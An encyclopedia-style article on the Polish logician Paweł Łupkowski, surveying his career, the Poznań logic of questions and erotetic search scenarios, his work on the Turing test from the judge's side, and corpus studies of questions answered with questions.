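# Paweł Łupkowski: career and work in logic and cognitive science

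## Education, posts and the Poznań logic of questions

Paweł Łupkowski is a Polish logician and cognitive scientist at the Faculty of Psychology and Cognitive Science of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. He has written on the role of questions in reasoning and dialogue, on how people react to robots, and on the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell its written answers from a human's.

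### Career

It is unclear where Łupkowski took his first degree or in what subject. He was publishing before he had a doctorate. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a short historical paper by him on the Turing test, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2006.

Łupkowski took his doctorate in 2009 at the Institute of Philosophy of Maria Curie-Skłodowska University in Lublin. Andrzej Wiśniewski, a logician from Poznań, supervised the thesis, and Adam Grobler and Marek Hetmański reviewed it (Łupkowski 2010, preface). Wiśniewski, in *Curriculum Vitae*, translates its title as *The Turing Test and the Logic of Questions*. Łupkowski expanded the thesis into a book, *Test Turinga. Perspektywa sędziego* ("The Turing Test: The Judge's Perspective"), which examines the test from the questioner's side. It was published in Poznań with money from the Institute of Psychology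 at the university there, and Łupkowski did the typesetting himself.

Lublin already had a connection with the study of questions through the philosopher Leon Koj, who worked there. Koj wrote a book on questions with Wiśniewski in 1989 and was one of the referees for Wiśniewski's habilitation in 1991. The habilitation is the Polish degree above the doctorate, awarded for a substantial body of independent research.

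Łupkowski had his habilitation by 9 January 2021, when he signed *Recenzja habilitacyjna dorobku dra Mateusza Hohola*, a review of another scholar's application for the same degree, as "dr hab., prof. UAM". The year and discipline of his habilitation, the body that awarded it and the work he submitted remain unclear, as do the posts he held between his doctorate and the review. His 2016 book on how people answer questions with questions appeared in that period, but it is unknown whether he submitted it for the degree.

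The review shows something of Łupkowski's standing outside logic. The Council of Scientific Excellence, a national body with a role in awarding Polish academic degrees, had requested it for a degree in psychology. The candidate, Mateusz Hohol, had moved from philosophy to studying how people think about numbers and geometry. Łupkowski recommended that the application go forward and praised, among other things, Hohol's care in publishing raw data, scripts and research tools along with his papers.

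"Prof. UAM" means a professor's post at the university, whose Polish abbreviation is UAM. The title of professor that the President of Poland confers is a separate and higher distinction, which Wiśniewski received in 1999. Łupkowski still appears with the university rank in *Tematy badawcze Wydziału Psychologii i Kognitywistyki UAM w roku 2026*, his faculty's list of research topics for 2026. The list names him as leader of a project on human attitudes to artificial agents, with Marcin Jukiewicz, Dawid Ratajczyk, Aleksandra Wasielewska and Agata Dymarska. The team plans meta-analyses of earlier results and its own studies using pictures, audiovisual material and real robots.

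### The group in Poznań

Faculties of psychology rarely include a group of logicians, but this one does because of how the university reorganized. Until 2019, when the university created the present faculty, psychology was one institute in a larger Faculty of Social Sciences. The photographs in Wydział Nauk Społecznych UAM's *Nauki humanistyczne i społeczne wobec problemów współczesnego świata* (2015), a volume from that older faculty, come from the archives of the institutes of philosophy, cultural studies, psychology and sociology, and of a department of religious studies. The psychology institute included logic by 2005, when Wiśniewski returned to Poznań after a decade in Zielona Góra and took charge of the institute's Section of Logic and Cognitive Science. By 2018 the institute had a Department of Logic and Cognitive Science, which is now part of the new faculty.

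Wiśniewski has worked on questions since his master's thesis of 1981. He wrote his doctorate, on how sets of sentences generate questions, under Tadeusz Kubiński, who had his own theory of questions. His main books on the subject are *The Posing of Questions* (1995) and *Questions, Inferences, and Scenarios* (2013). With Łupkowski he wrote "Turing interrogative games", a 2011 paper on whether the Turing test is an adequate test of thinking. His *Selected Publications* also lists a 2017 paper, written with Łupkowski, Mariusz Urbański and others, on the Erotetic Reasoning Corpus, a data set for research on how people handle questions in natural language.

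The logicians Urbański and Dorota Leszczyńska-Jasion were also Wiśniewski's doctoral students. Like Łupkowski, they took their doctorates outside Poznań. Both did so in Zielona Góra, Urbański in 2001 and Leszczyńska-Jasion (then Leszczyńska) in 2006. Urbański's page at Adam Mickiewicz University lists him as dean of the faculty and head of its Reasoning Research Laboratory. His joint work with Łupkowski concerns reasoners who have to get their information from somebody else. In a 2018 paper with Ondrej Majer and Michal Peliš, they treated each reply from an outside source as an update to what the questioner knows. In a 2025 paper, Łupkowski and Urbański considered how an agent with several sources should manage its list of open questions among them.

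Łupkowski and Leszczyńska-Jasion have written together about what to do when a question does not get a straightforward answer. In 2015 they published a procedure by which an information system can reply to a user's question with a helpful question of its own, and implemented it in the programming language Prolog. Łupkowski's author page in BazHum, a Polish journal archive, lists the paper under both names. A year later they wrote about an agent that breaks a hard problem into smaller ones and then fails to solve some of them.

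### When a question follows

Almost all of this joint work draws on Inferential Erotetic Logic (IEL), Wiśniewski's logic of questions. "Erotetic" comes from the Greek word for a question. Ordinary logic studies inferences between statements, and a good inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Questions are neither true nor false, so that standard does not carry over to them. But people also reason their way to questions, well or badly, and IEL supplies a standard for this reasoning. For example, a doctor who hears about a fever and a recent trip asks about malaria, and a colleague can say whether the question was sensible.

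The Poznań logic of questions starts from direct answers, the statements that settle a question exactly as the questioner put it. "Is it raining?" has two direct answers, "it is raining" and "it is not raining". "Who is the eldest, Ann, Ben or Carl?" has three. "Not Carl" is a useful reply but not a direct answer, because it leaves two candidates. In the formal language, a question consists of a question mark and a list of its direct answers, ?{A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ}, which must contain at least two different statements. Nothing else about the question matters to the logic, including its wording and the motive for asking it. A question is *sound* if at least one of its direct answers is true. "Is your sister older or younger than you?" is not sound when put to an only child.

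Statements alone can give rise to a question, and Wiśniewski's name for this relation is *evocation*. A set of statements X evokes a question Q when

1. the truth of everything in X guarantees that at least one direct answer to Q is true, and
2. X does not entail any single direct answer to Q.

Suppose a detective knows only that either the butler or the cook took the silver. This evokes the question "Was it the butler or the cook?", since one of the two answers must be true and the detective cannot yet deduce which. If the detective then learns that the cook is innocent, the question is no longer evoked, because what the detective knows now entails that the butler did it. The question would also not be evoked if the detective had never known that the thief was one of those two, since the thief might be the gardener. Evocation therefore differs from ordinary entailment, where adding premises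 never cancels a conclusion.

More often a question comes out of another question. Somebody wants to know one thing and, to find it out, asks about something else. IEL captures the step with *erotetic implication*, to which Wiśniewski devoted a paper in 1994. A question Q implies a question Q₁ on the basis of a set of statements X when both of these conditions hold:

1. For every direct answer to Q: if that answer is true and everything in X is true, then at least one direct answer to Q₁ is true.
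2. For every direct answer to Q₁: if that answer is true and everything in X is true, then a true answer to Q lies within some non-empty part of Q's list of direct answers that is smaller than the whole list.

The first condition keeps the reasoner from passing from a sound question to an unsound one. If Q has a true answer and the background statements are true, Q₁ also has a true answer. The second condition concerns usefulness and requires every possible answer to Q₁ to narrow down the possible answers to Q. When Q is a yes-or-no question, it has only two possible answers, so narrowing them down means settling Q.

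### A worked search

Suppose the main question is whether the order can go out today (A), and the questioner knows that A holds exactly when both the customer has paid (B) and the item is in stock (C).

By the definition above, the main question does not imply the question of whether the customer has paid, although that is the natural one to ask straight away. The soundness condition is met, since the customer either has paid or has not. The usefulness condition is not, because only one of the two replies narrows the list of answers to the main question. "No" settles it, since the order cannot go out without payment, but "yes" leaves both answers open, because the outcome then depends on the stock.

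The main question does imply a larger one: which of B and C hold? This joint question has four direct answers:

- B and C both hold.
- B holds and C does not.
- C holds and B does not.
- Neither holds.

Exactly one of the four answers is true, whatever the facts, so the question is sound. Each answer also decides the main question. The answer that both hold yields A, and the other three each yield "not A", so both conditions are met.

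The reasoner can now move from the joint question to "is it B?". If B holds, the true answer to the joint question is one of the two that include B, and otherwise it is one of the other two. Either reply narrows four possible answers to two, which is all the usefulness condition requires. So the main question implies the joint question, and the joint question implies the question about B, but the main question does not imply the question about B. Erotetic implication is therefore not transitive, and a reasoner who wants to justify the question about payment has to keep the middle step.

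Nobody need ever put that middle question to the warehouse or the accounts office. It is a step in the questioner's own reasoning. The questions that go out are the simple ones, and the second depends on the reply to the first:

```
Is it A?
(known: A holds exactly when B and C both hold)
Which of B and C hold?
Is it B?
├── no  → not A
└── yes → Is it C?
          ├── no  → not A
          └── yes → A
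```

This tree is an *erotetic search scenario*, a kind of plan that Wiśniewski presented in a 2003 paper. The root contains the main question and what the questioner already knows, and every branch ends in a direct answer to the main question. Each auxiliary question must follow, by erotetic implication, from a question higher up the same branch, with the help of statements that are also higher up. Where a question needs an answer from outside, the tree splits into one branch for each of its direct answers. Apart from these answers, every statement on a branch must be part of the initial knowledge or follow from statements above it. In the example, "not A" appears directly under the reply "no" to the question about B, because that reply and the known link between A, B and C entail it.

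Wiśniewski proved that if the main question is sound and the initial statements are true, then at least one branch of such a plan contains only true statements and sound questions and ends in a true answer to the main question. He calls this result the Golden Path Theorem. A questioner who gets truthful replies follows such a branch.

The guarantee does not cover speed. By the definition, a plan that asks about C first is just as good a scenario as the one above. Starting with B takes one question if B is false and two if it is true, or 1 + *p* questions on average, where *p* is the probability that B is true. It is therefore faster on average to start with the condition that is more likely to fail. If nearly all customers pay promptly but the warehouse often runs out, the question about stock should come first. This reasoning relies on probability, which has to be added to IEL.

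The usefulness condition may also not fit the way people reason. A clerk would ask about the payment at once, without thinking of a four-way question, and few would call that a mistake. But the strict condition does rule out plans in which an unhelpful reply leaves the questioner unable to proceed. Wiśniewski has himself looked at looser relations, in a 2002 talk in Ghent on "weak erotetic implications".

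A simpler difficulty is that a source may not know the answer. If the accounts office cannot say whether the customer has paid, the tree above has no branch for its reply. Leszczyńska-Jasion and Łupkowski addressed this problem in their 2016 paper on unsolved sub-problems by combining search scenarios with the American logician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic. In Kleene's logic a statement can be true, false or undetermined, and "B and C" is false if either part is false, even if the other is undetermined. The search can therefore continue when the accounts office cannot answer. The questioner asks the warehouse, and if the item is out of stock, the order cannot go out, whether or not the customer has paid. The main question stays open only if the item is in stock.

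Łupkowski has used the scenario more than any other part of IEL. *A Formal Approach to Exploring the Interrogator's Perspective in the Turing Test* (Łupkowski, 2011) applies it to a questioner who has to decide from typed replies alone whether the hidden player is a human or a machine.

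## The Turing test from the questioner's side

### A reply for everything

Łupkowski's earliest work on the Turing test concerned the objection that a machine could pass by looking up stored replies to everything a questioner could type, yet nobody who knew how it worked would call it intelligent. Philosophers usually credit this idea to Ned Block, an American philosopher of mind. Łupkowski (2006), in *Some historical remarks on Block's “Aunt Bubbles” argument*, credited the Polish writer Stanisław Lem instead. In that paper, Łupkowski already called the objection the Complete Conversation System Claim (CCSC), and he still discusses it under that name.

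Block limits the test to one hour. His programmers write down every string of characters that a person could type in that time and choose one sensible reply to each. Then they list everything the questioner could type next and choose replies again, repeating this until the hour is full. This produces a tree of conversations, and each test follows one path through it. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers may imagine answering as Block's Aunt Bubbles would. Nobody could build such a machine, because thirty keys allow more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of just a hundred characters, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

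Lem formulated his version in 1963 and published it in *Summa technologiae* (1964). He imagined a gramophone the size of a planet that holds a hundred trillion recorded answers, where the sound pattern of a question sets off the right record. Lem added that a convincing gramophone would need recordings of whole conversations as well as single answers. Block published his first version in 1978, and Łupkowski accepts that the two men had the idea independently.

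Łupkowski's own later paper, *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim* (2024), contains evidence against the claim that Lem was first. It quotes a 1956 preface by the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, published seven years before Lem. They describe a machine that looks up every response in a "dictionary" and would satisfy Turing without thinking in the usual sense. Their machine also takes the history of the exchange into account, so Lem was not the first to think of storing more than single answers either, though he came fifteen years before Block. Łupkowski presents all these versions together and does not return to the question of who was first.

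It is also doubtful whether Lem meant the gramophone as an objection to the test. He wrote that if behaviour alone decides whether a machine is conscious, we would have to call the gramophone conscious, which is false. But Marek Picha argues in *The Gramophone* (2021) that Lem's main point was the computational naivety of such machines, and that Lem rejected the best-known argument of this family, John Searle's Chinese Room.

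In Searle's story, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book in English. People outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. Łupkowski counts this as another case of the CCSC, with the rule book in place of the stored replies. The two match only loosely, because Searle's rule book could contain any program, including one that works out its answers.

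### Is the objection a straw man?

Łupkowski argues that the CCSC rests on a misreading, because Turing was not defining intelligence. As he reconstructs the objection, the test defines intelligence as success in conversation, but the stored-reply machine succeeds without intelligence, so the definition is wrong.

His evidence comes from Turing's own words. In 1950 Turing dismissed the question of whether machines can think as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and asked instead how a machine would do in a game. In a BBC discussion in 1952 he said that the new question was not the same as the old one but was close enough for his purpose. He also declined to define thinking, and suggested the名 "Grade A" for machines that pass, to avoid begging the question.

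Łupkowski adds a distinction from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Intelligence A is an organism's inborn potential to learn, intelligence B is the ability a person actually shows in life, and intelligence C is a score on a particular test. On Łupkowski's reading, the critics treat the Turing test as a measure of A or B, while Turing was interested only in C. A machine that passes has earned the score regardless of its method, so an unintelligent machine that passes does not refute Turing's claims.

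Searle also complained that the test looks only at behaviour. Łupkowski agrees but sees no fault in that, since nobody has offered a better test that people could carry out. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed testing robots on all human behaviour, without specifying what that includes. The philosopher Paul Schweizer wanted a whole type of machine to match what humans have achieved over their history, such as creating language, tools and games.

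Block could grant all of this. He needs only the logical possibility of an unintelligent machine that passes, because one possible case shows that passing does not guarantee intelligence. That conclusion holds against anyone who believes in the guarantee, whether or not Turing did. Łupkowski partly concedes this when he writes that the CCSC may be useful against the computational model of mind, and is a straw man only when philosophers aim it at Turing's test in particular. So he may be right about Turing, but the straw man charge does little to show that passing the test is a sign of intelligence. Łupkowski also quotes with approval the philosopher Daniel Dennett's summary of Turing's proposal, that whatever thinking is, anything that could pass "would surely have it", which is the guarantee Block denies.

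Łupkowski gives a better defence in his 2010 book, where he treats passing the test as evidence of intelligence. The reasoning is abductive. If a machine passes, its intelligence would explain why, so we have grounds to suspect that it is intelligent. Doctors reason from symptoms to diseases in the same way. The mere possibility of another cause does not cancel this evidence. To dismiss it, someone would need a reason to think that the machine was working from stored conversations, and no such machine could exist.

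### Turing's rules, from six texts

The book begins with what Turing proposed. Łupkowski thinks that many disputes arise because critics read only Turing's 1950 paper or rely on a general idea of the test. He therefore works from six texts written between 1948 and 1953.

The earliest text, Turing's report for the National Physical Laboratory, describes a chess experiment. One person, A, plays chess badly. Another, B, operates a "paper machine" by following a chess program with pencil and paper. A third, C, also a poor player, sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the paper machine. Turing remarked that C might find it hard to tell which, and that he had tried a version of the experiment. Łupkowski regards it as a prototype of the Turing test and devoted a separate paper to it in 2019. The experiment supports his view that Turing was not trying to define thinking, since a chess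 game between weak players would clearly not serve as a definition.

The 1950 paper starts from a party game in which a questioner has to work out which of two hidden players is a man and which a woman. A machine then takes one player's place. In the later texts Turing mentions only a simpler version with one questioner and one hidden player, and Łupkowski adopts this one. He reconstructs these rules:

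- The questioner should not be an expert on computers.
- Each questioner judges several times, and the hidden player is sometimes a human, so that nobody can simply answer "machine" every time.
- The questions may be about anything, though yes-or-no questions are a good place to start.
- The machine should answer as a person would. It may use tricks, such as pausing before it gives the result of a sum or making spelling mistakes.
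- The test ends when the questioner gives a verdict.

The later texts rule out some scholars' literal reading of the 1950 paper, in which the test is whether a machine can imitate a man who is imitating a woman. Other critics mock Turing for his failed prediction in 1950 that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the player correctly after five minutes. But when a colleague asked him in 1952 how long it would take a machine to succeed if no questions were barred, he said at least a hundred years.

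Turing's rules also leave open how often to repeat the test, how long each round should last, what share of wrong verdicts counts as a pass, and how the questioner should choose the questions. Łupkowski found almost nothing in the literature on this last point, although it contained plenty of advice for the machine. In the book, he asks whether the questioner has a best strategy, one that leads to the right verdict.

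### Questions no program can cover

One approach to this question uses two notions from the theory of computation. A set is *decidable* if a program can determine whether any given item belongs to it. A set is *listable* (technically, "recursively enumerable") if a program can print its members one by one so that each eventually appears. Every decidable set is listable, but some listable sets are not decidable, and some sets are not listable.

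Some questions have infinitely many direct answers, such as "Which whole number am I thinking of?" The logician David Harrah proved that if a program can list a language's questions and the infinitely many answers to each, then some set of sentences in that language is not the set of answers to any of its questions.

A diagonal construction shows why. It numbers the sentences 0, 1, 2 and so on, then goes through the answers to the first question until it finds one with a higher number than any sentence already dealt with. It leaves that sentence out of the new set, along with any lower ones still undecided, and puts the next sentence in. It repeats this for each later question in turn. The new set is infinite and decidable, and it differs from each listed question's set of answers.

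Wiśniewski and Jerzy Pogonowski extended the theorem by considering languages in which every infinite decidable set of sentences is the set of answers to some question. They found that in such a language, either no program can list the questions with infinitely many answers, or at least one of these questions has answers that no program can list. Łupkowski assumes that a program can list the questions, so he concludes that the language contains a question whose answers no program can list. He calls such a question "unreachable" (*niedościgłe*).

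In "Turing Interrogative Games" (2011), Łupkowski and Wiśniewski turned the Turing test into a game between a questioner and a machine. In each round the questioner states a condition and asks a question. In one of Turing's own examples, the questioner describes the chess pieces on the board and asks for the next move. Using a finite stock of algorithms, the machine must give an answer that is correct under the condition or state that there is none. If it fails in any round, it loses the game. The questioner decides when to stop, and every game ends, but there is no upper limit on the number of rounds.

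Suppose the language contains an unreachable question. The machine's algorithms can produce only a listable set of answers to it, so they must miss at least one. If the questioner sets a condition under which the missing answer is the correct one, the machine produces nothing and loses. Any game the machine has won could therefore have gone on until it lost, and, as Łupkowski puts it, the machine always loses to a questioner who is "stubborn enough". The questioner does not have to know in advance which question will defeat the machine.

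Under the conditions of the theorem, a machine loses whether or not it thinks, which Łupkowski and Wiśniewski call "The Trap". Avoiding this requires dropping the conditions, for example by using a poorer language. But then, according to their abstract on PhilPeople, a machine's success need not be a convincing argument that it thinks. One reason is that there could then be a mechanical procedure that covers every question.

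In the book, Łupkowski also concludes that the theorem applies to any player that relies only on algorithms, which could include a human. The test would then separate players that use only algorithms from those that do not, rather than machines from people. He adds that the judge has no good moment to declare a player human, because however well the player has answered, it could still be a machine that has not yet met the question it cannot handle.

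These results depend on two ways in which the game is stricter than Turing's test. Turing wanted answers like a person's, and people make mistakes. In his sample dialogue, the player takes thirty seconds over an addition and gets it wrong, which is clever in Turing's test but would lose the interrogative game at once. Most people would lose nearly as fast. The theorem also requires a conversation with no fixed limit, while Turing had a few minutes in mind.

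The time limit matters for the CCSC too. Łupkowski suggests that the stored-reply machines also fall into The Trap, because they depend on an algorithm that always has a suitable answer. This objection has some force against Lem's gramophone, which is supposed to answer all possible questions, but none against Block's machine. A person can type only finitely many different strings in one hour, so Block's table of replies is finite, and a program can always look up replies in a finite table. The machine therefore remains logically possible, which is all that Block's argument requires. Łupkowski was more careful in 2010, when he wrote that the theorem does not apply directly to such machines because they respond to remarks of every kind, not only questions.

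### A plan for the judge

The other approach uses erotetic search scenarios, the branching plans of questions described above. Łupkowski builds this model in the book and in *A Formal Approach to Exploring the Interrogator's Perspective in the Turing Test*. The judge has to check the player's claim to be human. The judge's beliefs about people are at the root of the tree.

In one version, the judge believes that every human meets certain conditions and that only a human meets them all. The plan then works like the search about the customer's order, where both payment and stock were necessary. In the other version, the judge believes that a player who meets any one of the conditions is human and that a player who meets none is not.

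It would be pointless to put the conditions to the player directly. A machine can easily print "yes" when somebody asks whether it has common sense. Łupkowski therefore separates what judges ask themselves from what they ask the player. The judge holds beliefs of the form "if this player is human and I ask Q₁ in this situation, the answer will be o₁". With two such beliefs the plan looks like this:

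```
Is the player human?
(believed: a human would answer Q₁ with o₁ and Q₂ with o₂,
 and only a human would do both)
Which of these answers does the player give?
Does the player answer Q₁ with o₁?
├── no  → not human
└── yes → Does the player answer Q₂ with o₂?
          ├── no  → not human
          └── yes → human
```

Only Q₁ and Q₂ go to the player. Łupkowski borrows example questions from the cognitive scientist Robert French, who thought the best way to expose a machine was to probe associations that people pick up simply by living. Would "Flugly" do as a stage name for a Hollywood star, or as a name for a teddy bear? Can coconuts serve as musical instruments? The judge can collect such questions in a small separate scenario and insert it into the main plan wherever they are needed.

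A judge who follows the plan will identify the player correctly, by the Golden Path Theorem, provided that the judge's initial beliefs are true. Łupkowski calls this a very strong assumption. The plan guarantees a verdict, but whether the verdict is correct depends on what the judge believes about people. Two judges could each follow a faultless plan and disagree about the same player. The model therefore does not give the judge a winning strategy, but it does explain why the choice of judge matters so much, as both Turing and Block had noticed.

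The plan is also too strict for real use, because people often give unexpected answers and a single one is enough for the verdict "not human". Łupkowski accepts that a practical version would need statistical rules, for instance on how many odd answers to tolerate, but he does not develop them.

The judge's expectations also matter. In 1993 Michael Mauldin entered his program ChatterBot in the Loebner competition, a yearly contest based on the Turing test, and it did not do especially well. It did much better as a character in the online game TinyMUD, where none of the human players suspected they might be talking to a program.

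### Tests without a human judge

If judges are the weak point, one remedy is to remove them, as Chris McKinstry proposed in 1997 with the Minimum Intelligent Signal Test. The test consists of items such as "You are a rock", about half of which should be answered "yes" and half "no". A large group of people answers them first. The machine then gets the items in random order, and its score is the share of its answers that match the people's. Guessing gives about 50 per cent, and a computer can mark the answers.

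Łupkowski and Patrycja Jurowska examined the proposal in a 2019 paper. Their abstract on PhilPeople identifies two claims made for the test. The first is that its common-sense questions are easy for people and hard for programs, and the second concerns the problem its design is meant to remove. There was already evidence against the first claim. In 2010 Łupkowski had described a program by Peter Turney that used word statistics from the internet to rate objects as musical instruments on a scale of 1 to 10. It gave a banana skin 1, a radio 4 and coconut shells 10, the same order that people chose. McKinstry had also complained that Turing's test gives only a yes or no result. Łupkowski replies that Turing meant people to repeat the test, which produces a success rate.

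CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, put a computer in the judge's place. The computer sets a single task and has to decide from the answer whether the user is human, so the task must be hard for programs and easy for people. Such tasks are difficult to design. Łupkowski recounts that Yahoo briefly used Gimpy, which showed seven distorted words and required users to identify three, until users found it too hard. In a study of another system, BaffleText, 33 people attempted 1,212 puzzles and solved 79 per cent. SemCAPTCHA, which Łupkowski and Urbański presented in 2008, requires the user not only to read several distorted words but also to use their meanings to pick the one that does not belong.

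### Language models

Łupkowski submitted the article on the straw man in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He mentions large language models only in a closing note, which cites work from 2023 and 2024, so at least part of it must have been written during revision. He writes that ChatGPT's humanlike conversation is exactly what the Turing test is about. He expects experiments to test it, and leaves open what their results would mean for psychology.

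Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported such an experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, and took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a humanlike character.

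## How people answer questions with questions

In the Turing test the judge asks and the other player answers, but in ordinary conversation the other person can also ask questions, often instead of answering. After his doctorate, Łupkowski began studying *question-responses*, replies that are themselves questions. He wanted to know when such a reply is reasonable and whether logic can determine which question it should be.

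Łupkowski did most of this work with Jonathan Ginzburg, a linguist in Paris who builds formal theories of dialogue. In *Query responses*, Łupkowski and Ginzburg (2016) searched the spoken part of the British National Corpus (BNC), a large collection of British English. They found 9,279 cases where someone responded to a question with another question, and 41,041 where the response was a statement. They put the share of question-responses at 22.61 per cent, but that is the number of question-responses divided by the number of statements. As a share of all these responses, it is about 18 per cent.

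The reason for replying with a question is often clear. In the BNC, one speaker asks, "Does anybody want to buy an Amstrad?" (a make of home computer), and another replies, "Are you giving it away?" The answer to the second question affects the answer to the first. Lauri Carlson proposed in 1983 that a speaker can reply to one question with another whenever the first question depends on the second. Erotetic implication is one way to define this dependence precisely.

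Dependence does not explain every case, though. If someone asks "What do you like?" and hears "What do you like?" in return, the second speaker may want to know before choosing or may be refusing to go first, and the wording is the same in both cases.

### Seven kinds of question-response

To find out what else people do, Łupkowski and Ginzburg began sorting examples from the BNC by what the second question does in the conversation (*A corpus-based taxonomy of question responses*, 2013). The 2016 article gives the full results for 1,051 pairs, nearly nine tenths of them from free conversation. The last column below shows how often the first question was later answered, leaving out clarification requests, which other researchers had already studied in detail.

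| Kind of reply | First question | Question in reply | Number | First question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | Why are you in? | What? | 832 | – |
| Dependent question | Do you want me to push it round? | Is it really disturbing you? | 108 | 68 |
| Question about the motive for asking | What's the matter? | Why? | 41 | 21 |
| Refusal to answer | Why is it recording me? | Well why not? | 26 | 3 |
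| Indirect answer | Is your job safe? | Well, whose job's safe? | 22 | all, by definition |
| Question about how to answer | What happened in your group? | Do you want me to go through every point? | 16 | 13 |
| Ignoring the question | I never got a set, did I? (during a game of Monopoly) | How much do you want for Fleet Street? | 6 | 1 |

Without the clarification requests, 219 pairs remain, and dependent questions make up almost half of them. Logicians who study questions had therefore been working on the largest remaining class. But a third of the 219 responses are more or less uncooperative, because the speaker challenges, refuses or ignores the first question. Theories that assume a shared goal explain little about these responses. The answer rates also suggest that the classes differ in practice, since the first question is usually answered after a dependent question but hardly ever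 after a refusal.

The mix of reply types varies with the setting. Łupkowski and Ginzburg added 362 pairs from conversations between adults and children, 45 from electronics tutorials and 8 from calls to travel agents. Children produced all 17 cases of ignoring in the adult-child conversations. In the tutorials and travel calls, 35 of the 53 replies were dependent questions. Tutors also dodged questions for the student's benefit. One tutor was asked about the colour code on resistors and replied, "Is that the first thing you need to know?"

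Łupkowski sorted all the pairs himself. To check his classes, four other people sorted a sample of 100 pairs, and each agreed with him on between 69 and 73 of them. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.61 to 0.67. All five chose the same class for only 51 pairs. The sample was harder than the collection as a whole because it contained 31 clarification requests, while a random sample would have had about 79.

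Some of the disagreement among annotators cannot be resolved. In one example, a parent asks what a fireman does with his axe, and the child replies by asking where the axe is. Two annotators thought the child was ignoring the question, two took the reply as a dependent question (what he does with the axe depends on where it is), and one called it a refusal.

### All the replies, in English and Polish

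*Characterizing the Response Space of Questions* (Ginzburg, Yusupujiang and colleagues, including Łupkowski, 2019) extended this work to replies of every kind. It proposed that every response to a question is a direct answer, an indirect answer, a question from one of the classes above, or a statement that serves the same purpose as one of those questions. The team tested this on 506 question-response pairs from the BNC, 256 from the electronics tutorials, 467 from MapTask, a corpus in which people give each other directions, and 205 from Spokes, a corpus of Polish conversation. The table shows the main results as percentages.

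| Reply | BNC | Tutorials | MapTask | Spokes (Polish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.3 | 77.5 | 79.0 | 51.7 |
| Indirect answer | 8.1 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 13.7 |
| Clarification request | 8.3 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| "I don't know" | 4.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| Ignoring the question | 4.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Dependent question | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Fewer than 3 per cent of the replies in any corpus fell outside the scheme, but this is less impressive than it sounds because some of the classes are very broad. The article classifies "It's raining", as a reply to "What's dolly's name?", as changing the topic, and with a class that broad it is hard to think of a reply that would not fit somewhere. The formal definition is stricter because it requires a third question that connects the new topic with the old one, but it is not obvious what question would connect the rain with the doll.

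Two annotators sorted the BNC pairs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.65. They disagreed on 94 of the 506 pairs, most often about whether an answer was direct or indirect, and typically after a "why" or "how" question. For Polish, the kappa among three annotators was 0.53, and the sample came from only four recorded conversations, about youth, wine and travel.

Ginzburg, Yusupujiang and colleagues (2022) enlarged the Polish sample to 694 pairs in a longer article of the same title, and added dialogue from films. Their abstract gives 678 pairs from films and, as before, 506 from the BNC, but a later summary by Łupkowski, Ginzburg and colleagues (2024), in *QRGS*, gives 911 and 607. According to that summary, direct answers rose to 64 per cent of the Polish replies, so the low figure in 2019 was probably due more to the small sample than to the language. In the films, 18 per cent of replies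 were indirect answers, which may reflect how scriptwriters write dialogue.

Questions about motive made up less than 1 per cent, too few to study closely or to train a program on. Łupkowski and colleagues therefore built an online game to collect the rarer replies. In one story, the player is head of security at a railway station where someone has planted a bomb. A bomb disposal officer, a journalist the player trusts, a journalist the player distrusts and a stranger in the crowd ask the same four questions, and the player has to answer, hint or evade depending on who is asking. In the pilot, 25 people produced 100 replies in five days. Such data can show how people evade a question when told to, but not how often they do it unprompted.

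### The rules of a dialogue

In *Query responses*, Łupkowski and Ginzburg also explain why each kind of question-response makes sense as a reply. They use KoS, Ginzburg's framework for dialogue. In KoS each speaker has a separate *gameboard*, a record of what the conversation has made public: the latest move, the facts the speakers share, and the questions under discussion with the current topic on top. Four of the rules, in simplified form, are enough for a short example:

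1. When somebody asks a question, it goes to the top of the list.
2. A speaker may respond to the top question with a statement about it, or with a question on which it depends.
3. When a speaker accepts a statement, the statement joins the shared facts, and every question that the facts now settle leaves the list.
4. When a reply has no bearing on the top question but concerns the same situation, the hearer records that the other speaker does not wish to discuss that question, and drops it.

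Ann asks Bob, "Do you want me to push it round?" By rule 1, this question goes on top of the list. Bob asks, "Is it really disturbing you?" Rule 2 permits this, because what Bob wants depends on whether the thing disturbs Ann. His question goes on top and hers moves down one place. If Ann says it does disturb her and Bob accepts this, his question leaves the list by rule 3. Hers is then on top again, and he can answer it.

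Suppose that Ann asks, "Is there just one car there?" and Bob responds, "Why is there no parking there?" Ann can connect this with her question only through the place they are both looking at, so she applies rule 4, drops her question and puts his at the top of her list. Bob behaves as if Ann had not spoken, so her question was never on the list in his gameboard. This is why KoS needs a gameboard for each speaker, while many other theories have one shared record.

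Other classes need a more complex model. Replying "Why?" to "What's the matter?" raises the issue of whether the second speaker wants to discuss the first question at all. Both issues must stay open at the same time, so a simple stack of questions is not enough. A clarification request concerns the words as well as their content. If Bob hears "Did Bo leave?" and does not know who Bo is, he has to set the whole utterance aside until he finds out.

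Erotetic implication relates the contents of questions, so alone it can handle dependent questions but not ignored or misheard ones. Ginzburg and colleagues thought in 2019 that a logic like IEL might cover all these cases if extended. KoS is also limited, because its rules determine which replies are coherent but not which of them would be most useful.

### From the logic to a dialogue system

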